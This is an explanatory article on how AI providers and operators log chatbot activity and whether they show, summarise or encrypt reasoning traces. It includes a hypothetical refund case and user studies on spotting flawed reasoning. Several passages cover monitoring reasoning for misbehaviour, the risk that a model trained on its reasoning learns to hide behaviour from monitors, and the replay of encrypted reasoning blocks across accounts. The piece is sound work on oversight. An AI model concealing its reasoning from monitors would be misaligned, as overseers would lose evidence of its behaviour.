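# Who can see a chatbot's reasoning and logs, and how they are stored

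## What a deployed chatbot records

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Many of these models write out intermediate working before they answer, and every exchange can also leave records of what the person typed, what the software looked up, what came back and how long it took. Some of this appears on the person's screen, some stays with the organisation whose website hosts the chatbot, and some never leaves the company that runs the model.

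A deployed chatbot usually involves two organisations. The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the model and serves it to others. The operator, such as a bank or a hospital, offers the chatbot to its own staff, its customers or the public. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when somebody uses ChatGPT at home. Which organisation holds a given record depends a good deal on whose computers did the work it describes.

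### From question to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rule for English of four characters per token, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. The ratio varies with the language and the model. Providers commonly charge by the token, and the operator's software can read the count for each request after the response arrives.

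The user's question is only part of the text the model receives. The operator also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can cover tone, forbidden subjects and when to use each tool. The software may add earlier messages or documents it has just retrieved from a database. A record of only what the user typed can therefore omit much of the text the model received.

Many chatbots can also act through tools, which are functions that a developer makes available to the model. The examples in OpenAI's *Function calling* include fetching account details and issuing a refund for a lost order. To use such a tool, the model generates a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and inputs. The operator's software runs the code and sends the result back in a second request, and the model then either answers or generates another call. Because these actions happen on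 the operator's side, the operator can log them without the provider's help. Providers also offer some built-in tools, for which the division between the provider's side and the operator's is less clear. Researchers often use the word "agent" for a system that strings several such steps together.

Reasoning models also generate a reasoning trace, known as chain of thought or thinking, in which they break the problem down and try out approaches. They produce it before the visible answer and sometimes between tool calls. It can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem and on how much effort the developer's settings allow. Users and operators may receive the trace as the model generated it, as a summary, in an encrypted form that only the provider can read, or not at all.

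### Logs, metrics and two kinds of trace

Observability is the ability to work out from a system's recorded outputs what it did and why it failed. The word comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán introduced it for linear systems. A linear system is observable if an engineer can estimate its internal state from its outputs alone. Software engineers use the word more loosely. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common formats for recorded outputs, describes observability as understanding a system from the outside by asking questions about it, including "Why is this happening?" Developers must write code in advance that emits the evidence needed to answer such questions.

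A deployed chatbot's records include logs, metrics and request traces. A log is a timestamped message from some part of the system. A chatbot's interaction log is the stored record of an exchange, including its prompts, answers, tool calls, files, times and identities. A metric is a number computed over many requests, such as the average delay or the share of requests that end in an error. A request trace records one request's path through every part of the system that handled it. It is made up of spans, which are timed records of single operations. Engineers usually view the spans as a stack of horizontal bars that shows which operations ran inside others and how long each took.

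These forms carry over to chatbots fairly directly. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents in which each agent run, model call and tool call can become a span, while token use and duration become metrics. The system's developers can use these records to connect a wrong answer to the tool call or model call that produced it. However, each agent writes its own log, so anyone who wants to follow a request across agents has to join the logs first.

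The word "trace" has two meanings here. A request trace might record that a model call lasted 3.2 seconds and used 200 tokens of reasoning, while the reasoning trace is the text of those 200 tokens. An engineer can therefore truthfully report full tracing of a chatbot without having stored any of its reasoning. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry's spans do not capture how an output arose from the reasoning before it. A developer can attach the text of messages and the system prompt to a span, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes both opt-in.

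Some designs keep a model's reasoning in the same log as other records, under a separate label. *AgentTrace* (2026) labels every log entry as cognitive, operational or contextual, with the model's deliberations under the first label. Logging reasoning this way seems to be less common. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of how agents create, organise and analyse their logs. They found that the logs commonly retain inputs, outputs and measurements, but fewer retain reasoning or the permissions under which the agent acted. Their explanation is that software can record an input or a delay by watching the system run, but somebody has to expose the reasoning deliberately. Where reasoning is missing, later analysis can only infer it. Watson, one system in their survey, reconstructs candidate reasoning from the inputs and outputs, and a reader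 could easily mistake this guess for a record of the agent's reasoning.

### A refund question

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a support chatbot on a provider's model. The shop allows refunds within 14 days for a change of mind and within 30 days for faulty goods. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked three weeks ago and asks for a refund. The chatbot politely but wrongly replies that the refund period is over.

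| Step | What the record can hold | Time taken | Where it first exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer sends the question | Text of the message, time, account, conversation number | – | Shop |
| The shop's software retrieves the refund policy | Name, version and text of the document | 0.2 s | Shop |
| The model generates a tool call to look up the order | 110 tokens of reasoning; the call, with the order number; token counts | 2.4 s | Provider |
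| The shop's software runs the lookup | Result (one kettle, delivered 21 days ago); success code | 0.3 s | Shop |
| The model generates the reply | 200 tokens of reasoning; text of the reply; token counts | 3.2 s | Provider |
| The customer reads the reply | A rating or a complaint, if the customer leaves one | – | Shop |

The shop's metrics show no problem with this exchange, which took 6.1 seconds and produced no errors. The request trace shows four successful operations in a sensible order. Only the interaction log reveals the mistake, because it contains the policy with its 30-day clause, the delivery date and the refusal. An administrator who reads it can also rule out the possibility that the software fetched the wrong document, but can't tell why the model went wrong. The model may have overlooked the clause on faulty goods, or it may have assumed that the customer caused the crack.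 A line in the reasoning trace such as "21 days since delivery, limit is 14" would support the first explanation, provided that the line reflects how the model arrived at its reply, which would have to be tested by experiment.

The research literature recognises failures of this type. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes an expenses agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, with every span in the request trace marked as complete. In another example, a patient asks an agent to move a medical appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no replacement. Each tool call returns a success code because each call worked, even though the agent made them in the wrong order.

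Many other failures can be explained without the model's reasoning. The same survey includes sample log lines from a refund system in which one agent checks the policy and another issues the payment. The policy agent approves a refund for a defective product but puts its explanation in a field named "reason", while the payment software requires "refund reason code". Within a third of a second, the log shows a warning about the mismatch and then a rejected payment request that identifies the missing field, so anyone with access to the log could diagnose the fault.

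Wang, Pei and colleagues also ran a small experiment on what a monitoring program can detect from ordinary records alone. They built 32 tasks, some of them order-processing workflows much like the kettle case, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted a fault, such as picking the wrong order or skipping the policy check. The program received the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results, errors and snapshots of the system's state, but no separate reasoning trace, because the researchers had switched off the model's thinking mode. It flagged all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms on the other 24. Because these were deliberate faults in tidy workflows, the result is weak evidence that a monitor would catch a misread clause in a real support queue.

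Providers tend to advise recording a lot. Mistral AI, a French provider, recommends observing "anything and everything!" and lists the prompt, retrieved documents, memory of earlier conversations, tools, model version, output, cost, delay, errors and user feedback. This advice is for developers who want to debug and improve a product, and it does not cover who else should be able to read the records.

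### Who might want the record

Four parties could have a use for the record of the kettle exchange, and they would want different things from it.

The user here is a customer who wants to know why the shop said no and whether there is anything to contest. One exchange is enough for that, and ideally the explanation comes with the refusal. In other deployments, the user is an employee who asks a company assistant about a contract. That employee may worry more about the employer having access to the record than about not having access themselves.

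An administrator is someone in the operator's organisation with authority over the chatbot's settings and records. The kettle case matters less to an administrator than how many other customers have received the same wrong answer since the shop last edited its policy page. Finding that number requires searchable records of many conversations, including which versions of the policy page and the model were used in each.

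The provider runs the model for many operators at once. It needs usage counts to bill them, and it may want text to investigate faults and misuse. The model generates the reasoning trace on the provider's machines, so the provider has the trace first and everyone else can see only what the provider chooses to pass on.

Finally, there are outside examiners, such as auditors, regulators, courts and researchers. They took no part in the original exchange, may examine it months later, and may have some reason to doubt the shop's and the provider's accounts of it. A record is of little use to them if either company could have edited it undetected or deleted it before they arrived.

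### A count without the text

Because the reasoning starts out with the provider, an operator can know that it took place, and how much of it there was, without being able to read it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows the table of token usage included in the response when an operator's software sends a request through the company's API (the channel by which one program sends requests to another). In the guide's example, the input was 75 tokens and the output was 1,186, of which 1,024 were reasoning.

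Reasoning thus made up about 86 per cent of what the model generated. By the rule of thumb for English, that is about 770 words of reasoning and at most about 120 words of answer, since output counts can include formatting tokens that nobody sees. OpenAI charges the same rate for reasoning as for the answer but does not show the reasoning text through the API, although a developer can request a summary. According to a newer version of the guide, which covers the GPT-6 generation, OpenAI still reports the exact number of reasoning tokens and withholds their text.

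If the model reaches its token limit while it is still reasoning, the operator may pay for the reasoning and receive only an "incomplete" status and a token count, with no answer. Token counts help with budgeting and with spotting requests that took unusually long. They would not help the shop with its kettle, because the count would be the same whether the model spent 200 tokens on the right clause or the wrong one.

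The requirement therefore has three parts. The records have to exist, which for the shop means that somebody turned on text capture before the customer wrote in. Somebody has to keep the records at least until the complaint arrives, and users and administrators have to be able to read them.

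## Who is shown a model's reasoning, and in what form

In the kettle case, the model generated 200 tokens of reasoning before its reply, and the line that would best explain the refusal is somewhere among them. Whether the shop or its customer reads that line depends on the form in which the provider passes on the reasoning and on what the shop does with what it receives.

### Four forms of the same reasoning

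The raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model generated it. An operator that receives it, such as a shop, can store it and search it for lines like "21 days since delivery, limit is 14". The shop decides how much of it the customer sees.

A reasoning summary is a shorter account of the raw trace, usually written by a second model. For example, a shop that uses a chatbot to handle refunds might see only that the model compared the delivery date with the refund policy. This would be true but would leave out the one detail the shop needs, the limit the model applied.

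Encrypted reasoning is a full copy of the raw trace, scrambled with a key that only the provider holds. The shop's software receives it and can store it, but people at the shop see only a long string of random-looking characters. The customer normally doesn't receive it.

When the reasoning is omitted, the response's field for reasoning text is empty, but the shop still gets the token count. The customer sees at most a sign that the chatbot is busy.

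A provider can combine these forms. One response may contain a summary or an empty field, followed by the encrypted raw trace in the next field. How long the provider keeps the readable original varies.

### Current practice

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the maker of Grok all withhold the raw reasoning trace of their current hosted language models from developers. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide, states that no display setting returns it. Developers can choose to receive a summary or no reasoning text. The default is a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, and no text on Opus 4.7 and newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. A developer who moves an existing chatbot to a newer model and changes nothing else can therefore stop receiving readable reasoning.

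Anthropic is also testing a setting that omits the reasoning but returns progress updates, short notes that some models write between tool calls. In the kettle case, one might read "Found the order, delivered 21 days ago. Checking it against the refund policy." The model writes these notes for the person watching, and the operator receives a summary of each. If the developer asks for ordinary summaries instead, progress updates and reasoning summaries arrive in the same kind of field, and the software can't tell them apart.

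At OpenAI, some developers must verify their organisation's identity before they can request a summary of a model's reasoning. In the company's example, the question is what the capital of France is. The summary uses 74 words for a six-word answer. Most of them are about keeping the answer brief and whether to add "a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, and none would help a reader check the answer.

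Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which the developer receives only the final output unless the request asks for summaries. Agent Studio, Google Cloud's tool for trying out prompts, instead shows summaries by default in a "Thoughts" panel. Google Cloud's *Thinking* at one point describes this panel as the "full thinking process" and later as a summary, and the second description fits Google's other documentation better. For image generation, Google Cloud includes intermediate text and pictures in the response unless the developer turns them off.

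Grok's maker, long known as xAI, now calls itself SpaceXSI in its documentation. According to its *Reasoning* page, last updated on 23 November 2026, developers can get summaries of Grok 4.7's reasoning. Users of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, are likewise told that current Grok models return only a summary. What developers see can also depend on which company gives them access to the model. Developers who use an older Grok model resold by Google get a count of reasoning tokens but no separate reasoning text, according to Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*.

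At Anthropic, the model that the developer calls does the reasoning, but a different model writes the summary, and the first model never receives it. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the summarising model also reviews the content and blocks anything harmful. Experiments can test how closely such summaries match the raw traces.

Asking the chatbot directly is an unreliable way to see its reasoning. On six recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic may refuse a request that tries to get the internal reasoning into the answer, and it labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Asking the chatbot to print everything it generated before answering might count as such a request, though asking why the shop turned down a refund does not obviously count.

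Summaries also go missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained that they had requested summaries and received none. A reply on the company's behalf called this known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools, which is often when an operator most wants an explanation. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced the empty summaries on three models of the GPT-5 generation. *Missing Gemini thought summaries* describes a case in which one method of calling Gemini 3 Pro Preview stopped returning summaries while another still returned them. These few forum posts can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that an operator who relies on summaries should check that they are still arriving.

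Operators of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 family and OpenAI's gpt-oss, have the raw reasoning trace from the start because they generate every token themselves. The developers of these models publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone can run them on their own computers. The models mark off their reasoning from the answer, so the operator's software can separate the two.

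If the operator rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company receives the trace first. OpenAI asks companies that host gpt-oss to return the raw trace to developers unless the developer opts out. It says its own hosted models will not do this "for the time being". It also tells developers to show end users a summary instead of the raw trace.

The table shows who can see the reasoning of each provider's models and in what form, with the date or newest model that the provider's documentation covers. Entries dated 2025 describe practice at that time.

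| Provider or model | Documentation covers | Consumer app | Developer interface | Encrypted copy sent to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Undated; Claude Fable 5.2 | Summaries since Claude 4 (May 2025) | Summary on request; omitted by default on newer models; no raw trace | With every block of reasoning |
| OpenAI | Undated; GPT-6.2 Astra | Screened summary in ChatGPT | Summary on request; no raw trace | By default when OpenAI does not store the response |
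| Google | Undated; Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long reasoning hidden in the Gemini app (2025) | Summary on request; shown by default in Agent Studio; no raw trace | With every reasoning step |
| SpaceXSI | 23 November 2026; Grok 4.7 | Reasoning partly obscured at Grok 3's launch (February 2025) | Summary; no raw trace | With every Grok 4.7 reply through its main interface |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Launch, January 2025 | Raw trace | Raw trace | None |
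| Qwen3, run by the operator | Launch, April 2025 | Operator decides | Raw trace | None needed |
| gpt-oss, run by the operator | Undated | Operator decides; OpenAI advises a summary | Raw trace | None needed |

A business that buys a ready-made assistant does not use the developer interface, and what its administrators can retrieve depends on the provider's export tools.

### Why an encrypted copy travels to the customer

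A language model retains nothing between requests. In a stateless service, the provider's server retains nothing either, so the operator's software has to send the whole conversation each time. The operator already has the messages and tool results, but not the hidden reasoning. Because the provider doesn't keep that reasoning, it sends the operator a copy that the operator can't read but can send back with the next request.

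In a stateless version of the kettle exchange, the reasoning would travel like this:

1. The shop's software sends the customer's message, the refund policy and a list of available tools.
2. The model generates 110 tokens of reasoning and a tool call to look up the order.
3. The provider encrypts the reasoning, returns it with the tool call and discards its own copy.
4. The shop's software runs the lookup and finds a kettle delivered 21 days ago.
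5. The software sends a second request containing the conversation so far, the encrypted block exactly as it arrived, and the result of the lookup.
6. The provider checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and places the reasoning back in the model's input. The model continues from there and writes its reply.
7. The provider encrypts the 200 new tokens of reasoning and returns them with the reply.

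Without the block, the model would receive its own tool call in step 6 but not the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a 2025 guide to o3 and o4-mini, reports that returning the reasoning improved results by about 3 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. This gain is modest, but the operator only has to pass along a block of text to get it.

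The alternative is a stateful service, in which the provider stores the conversation and gives the operator an identifier for it. The operator sends the identifier with the next message and doesn't have to send the reasoning back. Some organisations can't use this option because their own rules forbid the provider to store their data. Many of them have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts and outputs once it has served them, with stated exceptions. For these customers, OpenAI decrypts the reasoning they send back only in memory, never writes it to disk and discards it after generating the next response.

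A provider that returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning may still keep its own copy. Grok 4.7 returns an encrypted copy with every reply through SpaceXSI's main interface, even if the developer didn't ask for one. SpaceXSI says it may also store the trace on its own servers unless the developer explicitly requests the encrypted copy.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) examined these blocks as a customer. He could not read them, but their length increased with the amount of reasoning. When he changed any of the encrypted text, the provider's server returned an error, which is consistent with authenticated encryption, a method that both hides a text and reveals tampering. However, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, he could take an unmodified block from one account and submit it in another. He inferred that each company was probably using a single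 key for all its customers. In one test, a social security number from the reasoning on one account appeared in a reply on the other.

Both companies' current documentation describes tighter limits. Anthropic ties blocks from four recent models to the account that produced them or a linked account. OpenAI removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes reasoning if the operator's identifier for the end user changes or somebody has edited the earlier conversation. Neither company attributes these checks to Green's report. Anthropic had told him that it saw no security implications in his findings, and OpenAI had said it could not reproduce them.

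A business using the model may therefore store a trace it cannot read. Under an earlier edition of OpenAI's guide, developers in stateless mode had to request the encrypted copy each time, but now it arrives by default. If the shop saves complete responses in its interaction log, it collects these blocks even if nobody there decided to. When the customer complains, the line about the 14-day limit may well be in the log, but a search won't find it because the text is encrypted. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps the key but not the trace, so it and the shop could read the shop's copy only by working together.

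The block may also stop being usable for its original purpose. At Anthropic, no model other than Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can use blocks from either of them, so if the shop switches to another model, the service drops the old reasoning. To have something readable in the log, the shop's developers have to request summaries before the complaint arises.

### From hidden to open and back

Hosted providers took time to settle on summaries. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and showed ChatGPT users only a model-written summary of the reasoning. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the reasoning. It hoped to look for signs that the model was, for example, trying to manipulate the user. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning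 to comply with its policies or please users. It did not want the public to see reasoning without that training. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and said it had tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with results close to o1's on several tests. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that allowed others to train models on R1's output. Its chat app displayed the reasoning as the model generated it, so anyone with the app could now read a strong model's reasoning, including mistakes and new attempts.

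Anthropic followed in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose raw trace users could also read. The company argued that visible reasoning would help people trust and check answers and would help safety researchers. It called the display a research preview and listed drawbacks, including that attackers might learn from the reasoning how to get round the model's safeguards. Three months later, with Claude 4, it began using a smaller model to summarise long traces. By Anthropic's count, only about 5 per cent of traces were long enough to need summarising, so this changed little at first. Customers who wanted raw traces could contact the sales team about a special mode. The current guide lists no setting for raw traces, and on newer models even the summary is off until a developer turns it on.

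Google made the same change in 2025, when it replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported the outcry among developers and the response of Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind. He called the change "purely cosmetic", in that it did not affect the model's performance, but also told developers, "I hear that you all want raw thoughts, the value is clear".

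### The reasons for concealment, and the replies

Companies most plausibly hide the trace from developers to prevent copying, since developers are the customers most able to copy a model. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and traces let the new model imitate the working as well as the final answer. DeepSeek showed the value of this when it used about 800,000 samples curated with R1 to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, which then did much better at mathematics. When xAI launched Grok 3 a month later, Elon Musk said that the app obscured some of the model's reasoning to prevent this kind of copying. OpenAI describes its rules for removing encrypted reasoning as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic gives the vaguer aim of preventing misuse.

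Ordinary customers can fairly object that they are disadvantaged by a defence aimed at somebody else. The shop paid for 310 tokens of reasoning in the kettle exchange and can't read any of them. It couldn't use a summary to check the bill either, because providers charge for the full trace. The length of the encrypted block allows a rough check at best.

The checks on returned reasoning can also interfere with routine edits, such as correcting an earlier tool result or changing the system prompt in the middle of a conversation. With the newest OpenAI models, correcting a tool result makes the service drop any reasoning that came after it. With the newest Anthropic models, either edit can make the whole request fail. OpenAI reports why it removed the reasoning, so the developer can find the cause.

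The loss is most concrete in debugging. Google Cloud advises developers to review the model's thought process carefully, find where it went wrong and then rewrite the prompt. This is good advice, and in the kettle case it would lead the shop to make the clause on faulty goods more prominent. But it works only if the mistake appears in the summary, and "Checked the refund policy" would be an accurate summary whether the model read the policy correctly or not.

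Providers may be right to fear copying, but this suggests that they could distinguish between customers, for instance by giving raw traces to vetted organisations that agree not to train models on them. Anthropic's special mode of May 2025 was a step in that direction. Open-weight models weaken the case for secrecy only a little, since a rival can freely collect their traces but would still prefer those of a stronger model.

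Another reason is what the trace may contain. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss's raw trace could include harmful content, or information the operator did not mean to reveal, such as instructions in the system prompt. Suppose the shop had told its chatbot to offer a voucher before agreeing to a refund. The model might repeat that instruction in its reasoning, and a customer who read it would know to refuse the voucher and insist on a refund.

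This is a good reason for the shop to withhold the raw trace from customers, but a poor reason for the provider to withhold it from the shop, which wrote the instruction. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its advice for gpt-oss, where the people who deploy the model have the raw trace and their users get a summary. Harmful content in some traces doesn't require a provider to withhold all of them either. Anthropic already has a separate type of block for reasoning it has encrypted on safety grounds, and it could in principle encrypt only that reasoning and leave the rest readable.

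Kilpatrick told critics that only a very small share of Gemini app users read the reasoning and that hiding it made for a cleaner screen. Anthropic points out that omitting the text lets the visible answer start sooner, though it does not lower the price. These are reasons for hiding the reasoning by default, but they don't explain why a developer who asks for the raw trace and is willing to wait should be unable to get it.

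OpenAI's argument about monitoring is harder to answer because it claims that hiding the reasoning benefits the public. If customers could read raw traces, they would complain about the rude, strange or embarrassing ones, and the provider would be tempted to train the model to write better-looking reasoning. The model might then learn to omit whatever readers object to without changing its behaviour, and anyone monitoring the trace for that behaviour would lose their evidence. Showing customers a summary relieves some of this pressure, since the provider can make the summary presentable and leave the raw trace alone.

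Showing people a model's reasoning does not in itself train the model, so a provider could display the raw trace and commit not to train on people's reactions to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is some evidence that this can work, because Anthropic displayed its reasoning, which had not received the character training that shapes Claude's answers. However, Anthropic displayed the full reasoning for only about three months, which is too short to tell whether complaints would eventually have changed the training. Training on user ratings of answers might also accidentally affect the reasoning, since someone who reads an unpleasant trace may give a good answer a low rating.

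A provider that hides the trace may still be tempted to train it to look good, for instance because its own staff or automated graders read it. Customers couldn't notice the change without the raw text. The argument therefore depends on customers trusting the provider to leave the reasoning alone and to act on what its monitoring finds.

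## The case for showing reasoning and logs, and what readers do with them

Anyone who wants providers and operators to open their records needs a positive argument as well as replies to the reasons for secrecy. The usual argument has five premises:

1. People whom an answer affects, or who are responsible for it, need to be able to find out why the chatbot gave it.
2. The answer alone does not tell them.
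3. Reasoning traces and logs contain the missing information.
4. The people who receive these records can use them.
5. The benefit of showing the records exceeds the cost.

If all five premises are true, users and administrators should be able to see the records. Premise 1 is normative. It concerns what companies owe people, so no experiment could refute it, although it is easier to accept when a chatbot refuses a refund than when it names the capital of France. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical. Premise 5 is partly empirical and partly normative, since a shop can measure the hours its staff spend reading logs, but weighing one customer's refund against another's privacy takes a value judgement. The argument can also hold for logs but not for reasoning traces, or for administrators but not for customers.

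The word "why" in premise 1 can refer to a justification, meaning the facts and rules that support the answer, or to a cause, meaning whatever led the model to generate it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" for the supporting details that come with an answer, without assuming that those details describe how the model arrived at it. The customer with the cracked kettle mostly needs a justification. If the shop cites a 14-day limit and a delivery 21 days ago, the customer can look up the policy, find the 30-day clause for faulty goods and object without knowing what happened inside the model. The developer needs to know the cause in order to prevent the next wrong refusal.

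### What each reader would do with the records

Access to reasoning and logs could let users check an answer before acting on it and contest it afterwards. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that consumers are unlikely to entrust agents with consequential tasks if they can't see what the agents do. Some people want to see the reasoning. In *Showing "Reasoning Texts" or "Think" or "Chain of Thoughts" to Users*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, somebody building an assistant for colleagues asked how to show them the model's reasoning as ChatGPT does. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models and found that eight reviewed traces sometimes or often. However, the researchers picked these nine for their experience, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick has claimed that very few users of the Gemini app read its reasoning.

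The argument for showing administrators reasoning and logs is that it helps them debug, detect misuse and check quality. The fullest version of this argument concerns agents. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how. They argue by analogy with other kinds of delegation. Employers review their employees' work, shareholders rely on audits, and citizens can request government records, because people who hand over a task need to know how it was done. This need is more pressing with agents because they can take several consequential steps before a person notices anything.

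One of their examples is an agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates, makes the hiring decision and then assesses the people it hired. A bias in such a system might become apparent only across many decisions, perhaps years later. This is a good reason to keep logs of many conversations for a long time.

Misuse is a weaker argument for storing records. Chan and colleagues distinguish activity logs from real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's behaviour as it happens and can block it. They compare this to a messaging service that deletes harmful messages without keeping anybody's chat history. An operator could therefore prevent some misuse without a log. However, such a monitor can only catch problems that it can recognise at the time, and logs are one way to discover new ones.

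Outside examiners would use logs to reconstruct an incident and establish who was responsible. A deployer's log helps to show how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log may be better evidence of what the tool then did in the world. *Governing AI Agents* points out that software can automatically record its activities in detail, which makes an agent's actions in some ways easier to follow than a human employee's. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that government agencies work with developers to understand how agents behave, for example by analysing logs. It notes that researchers have protected privacy by giving agents test tasks. Such tasks are useful for studying an agent in general, but they can't establish what happened in a particular customer's case.

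Showing reasoning and logs doesn't require showing everything to everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each party only as much detail and as many records as its legitimate purpose requires. An auditor might start with the number of refused refunds, then read conversations with the names removed, and get an identifiable conversation only after showing a compelling need for it. Chan and colleagues don't recommend that anyone introduce their measures immediately.

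Chan and colleagues list internal reasoning among the things a log could hold, along with tool use and memory, so their work is sometimes relevant to reasoning traces. But they distinguish visibility from explainability, which they define as whether one can understand why a system generated a particular output. Most of their argument for interaction logs would hold even if every reasoning trace were blank, so showing reasoning needs a separate justification.

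### Two wrong refusals

In the kettle example, suppose the shop's software had retrieved last year's refund policy, which allowed 14 days for every kind of return. The model reads it, looks up the order, finds a delivery 21 days ago and replies that the refund period is over. An administrator couldn't tell from the reply alone what went wrong. But the log contains the name, version and text of the policy, so the administrator can compare it with the current one and find the mistake in a minute or two, then confirm the diagnosis by running the same question with the right document. A reasoning trace would add almost nothing, because a line such as "limit is 14" would only repeat the old policy.

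In the original version of the case, the software retrieved the correct policy and the model still refused, so the log can't show whether the model overlooked the clause on faulty goods or blamed the customer for the crack. The shop needs to know which happened, because a more prominent clause would help if the model overlooked it, and an instruction not to assign blame without asking would help if the model wrongly blamed the customer.

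Premise 2 is therefore true of both refusals, because neither the customer nor the shop can learn from the reply why it was wrong. But a reasoning trace might supply the missing explanation only for the refusal based on the correct policy. Even then, the shop could instead rewrite the clause, run the question 50 times, and see whether the refusals stop. With a faithful trace, one that reflects how the model arrived at the reply, the shop would know which rewrite to try first.

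The customer needs less than the shop does. A link to the current policy would be enough to win the argument in either case, because it contains the 30-day clause.

### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

Premise 4 requires that people can do something with the text. The simplest use is to read the reasoning and look for a mistake, which people can do reasonably well under favourable conditions. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 participants ten worked solutions each to school mathematics problems and asked them to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, to identify the faulty step. The error detection rate was 73.5 per cent for ordinary text and between 80.6 and 85.6 per cent for three interactive versions of the same reasoning, with features such as colour-coded numbers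 and buttons for moving through the steps. The rate was highest for a diagram of the steps, and its readers were also about seven seconds faster per solution.

This is the clearest evidence of a benefit, although it is mainly evidence about layout. Every group saw some kind of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better people do with reasoning than without it. The problems were also easy enough for most adults to solve themselves. Of the 500 solutions in the researchers' pool, 450 contained a planted error, which is probably a much higher error rate than a shop's customers would encounter.

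People are worse at noticing a missing step in a model's reasoning than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 participants a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's moral verdict with its reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in some of the reasoning, and they asked participants whether it contained a factual or logical error. Participants flagged 69 per cent of contradictions and 66 per cent of invented details, but only 39 per cent of the cases where the researchers had removed an essential step. They also flagged 15.5 per cent of the sound reasoning, so some of the detections were probably lucky.

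The kettle trace would be an omission. Both figures in "21 days since delivery, limit is 14" match the shop's records, but the trace never mentions the clause on cracked goods. An administrator who knows the policy might notice this quickly, but a customer who doesn't would read a short and convincing argument for the refusal. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most frequent error in the unedited reasoning of six models that process pictures and text, so readers may most often meet the mistakes they are worst at finding.

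In the same experiment, readers trusted the system less when they could see flaws in its reasoning. On a scale of 1 to 7, average trust was 3.2 after sound reasoning, 2.9 after reasoning with omissions, and 2.2 after reasoning with invented details. Trust also closely tracked whether readers agreed with the verdict, and those who agreed were less likely to find the error in the reasoning behind it. This might happen to help customers of a refund chatbot, because those who disagree with its answer have the most need to find a mistake.

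Asking people which format for showing reasoning they like is a poor way to choose one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 participants compare six formats on arithmetic, factual and logic problems, all generated with GPT-5. Participants preferred reasoning that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding planted errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they showed high trust and little willingness to check.

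Zhou and colleagues found that more structure helped. Their result may differ from Lim and colleagues' because they kept the reasoning fixed and made it easier to navigate, while Lim and colleagues compared texts that the model had organised in different ways. A heading such as "Plan" can make an argument look more careful without making any step easier to check.

### Following how one step led to another

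Readers can find a wrong number more easily than they can work out what the model used it for. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences of a reasoning trace influenced a later sentence. They used traces from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school mathematics problems. To find the real influences, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate the later sentence with all randomness turned off. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

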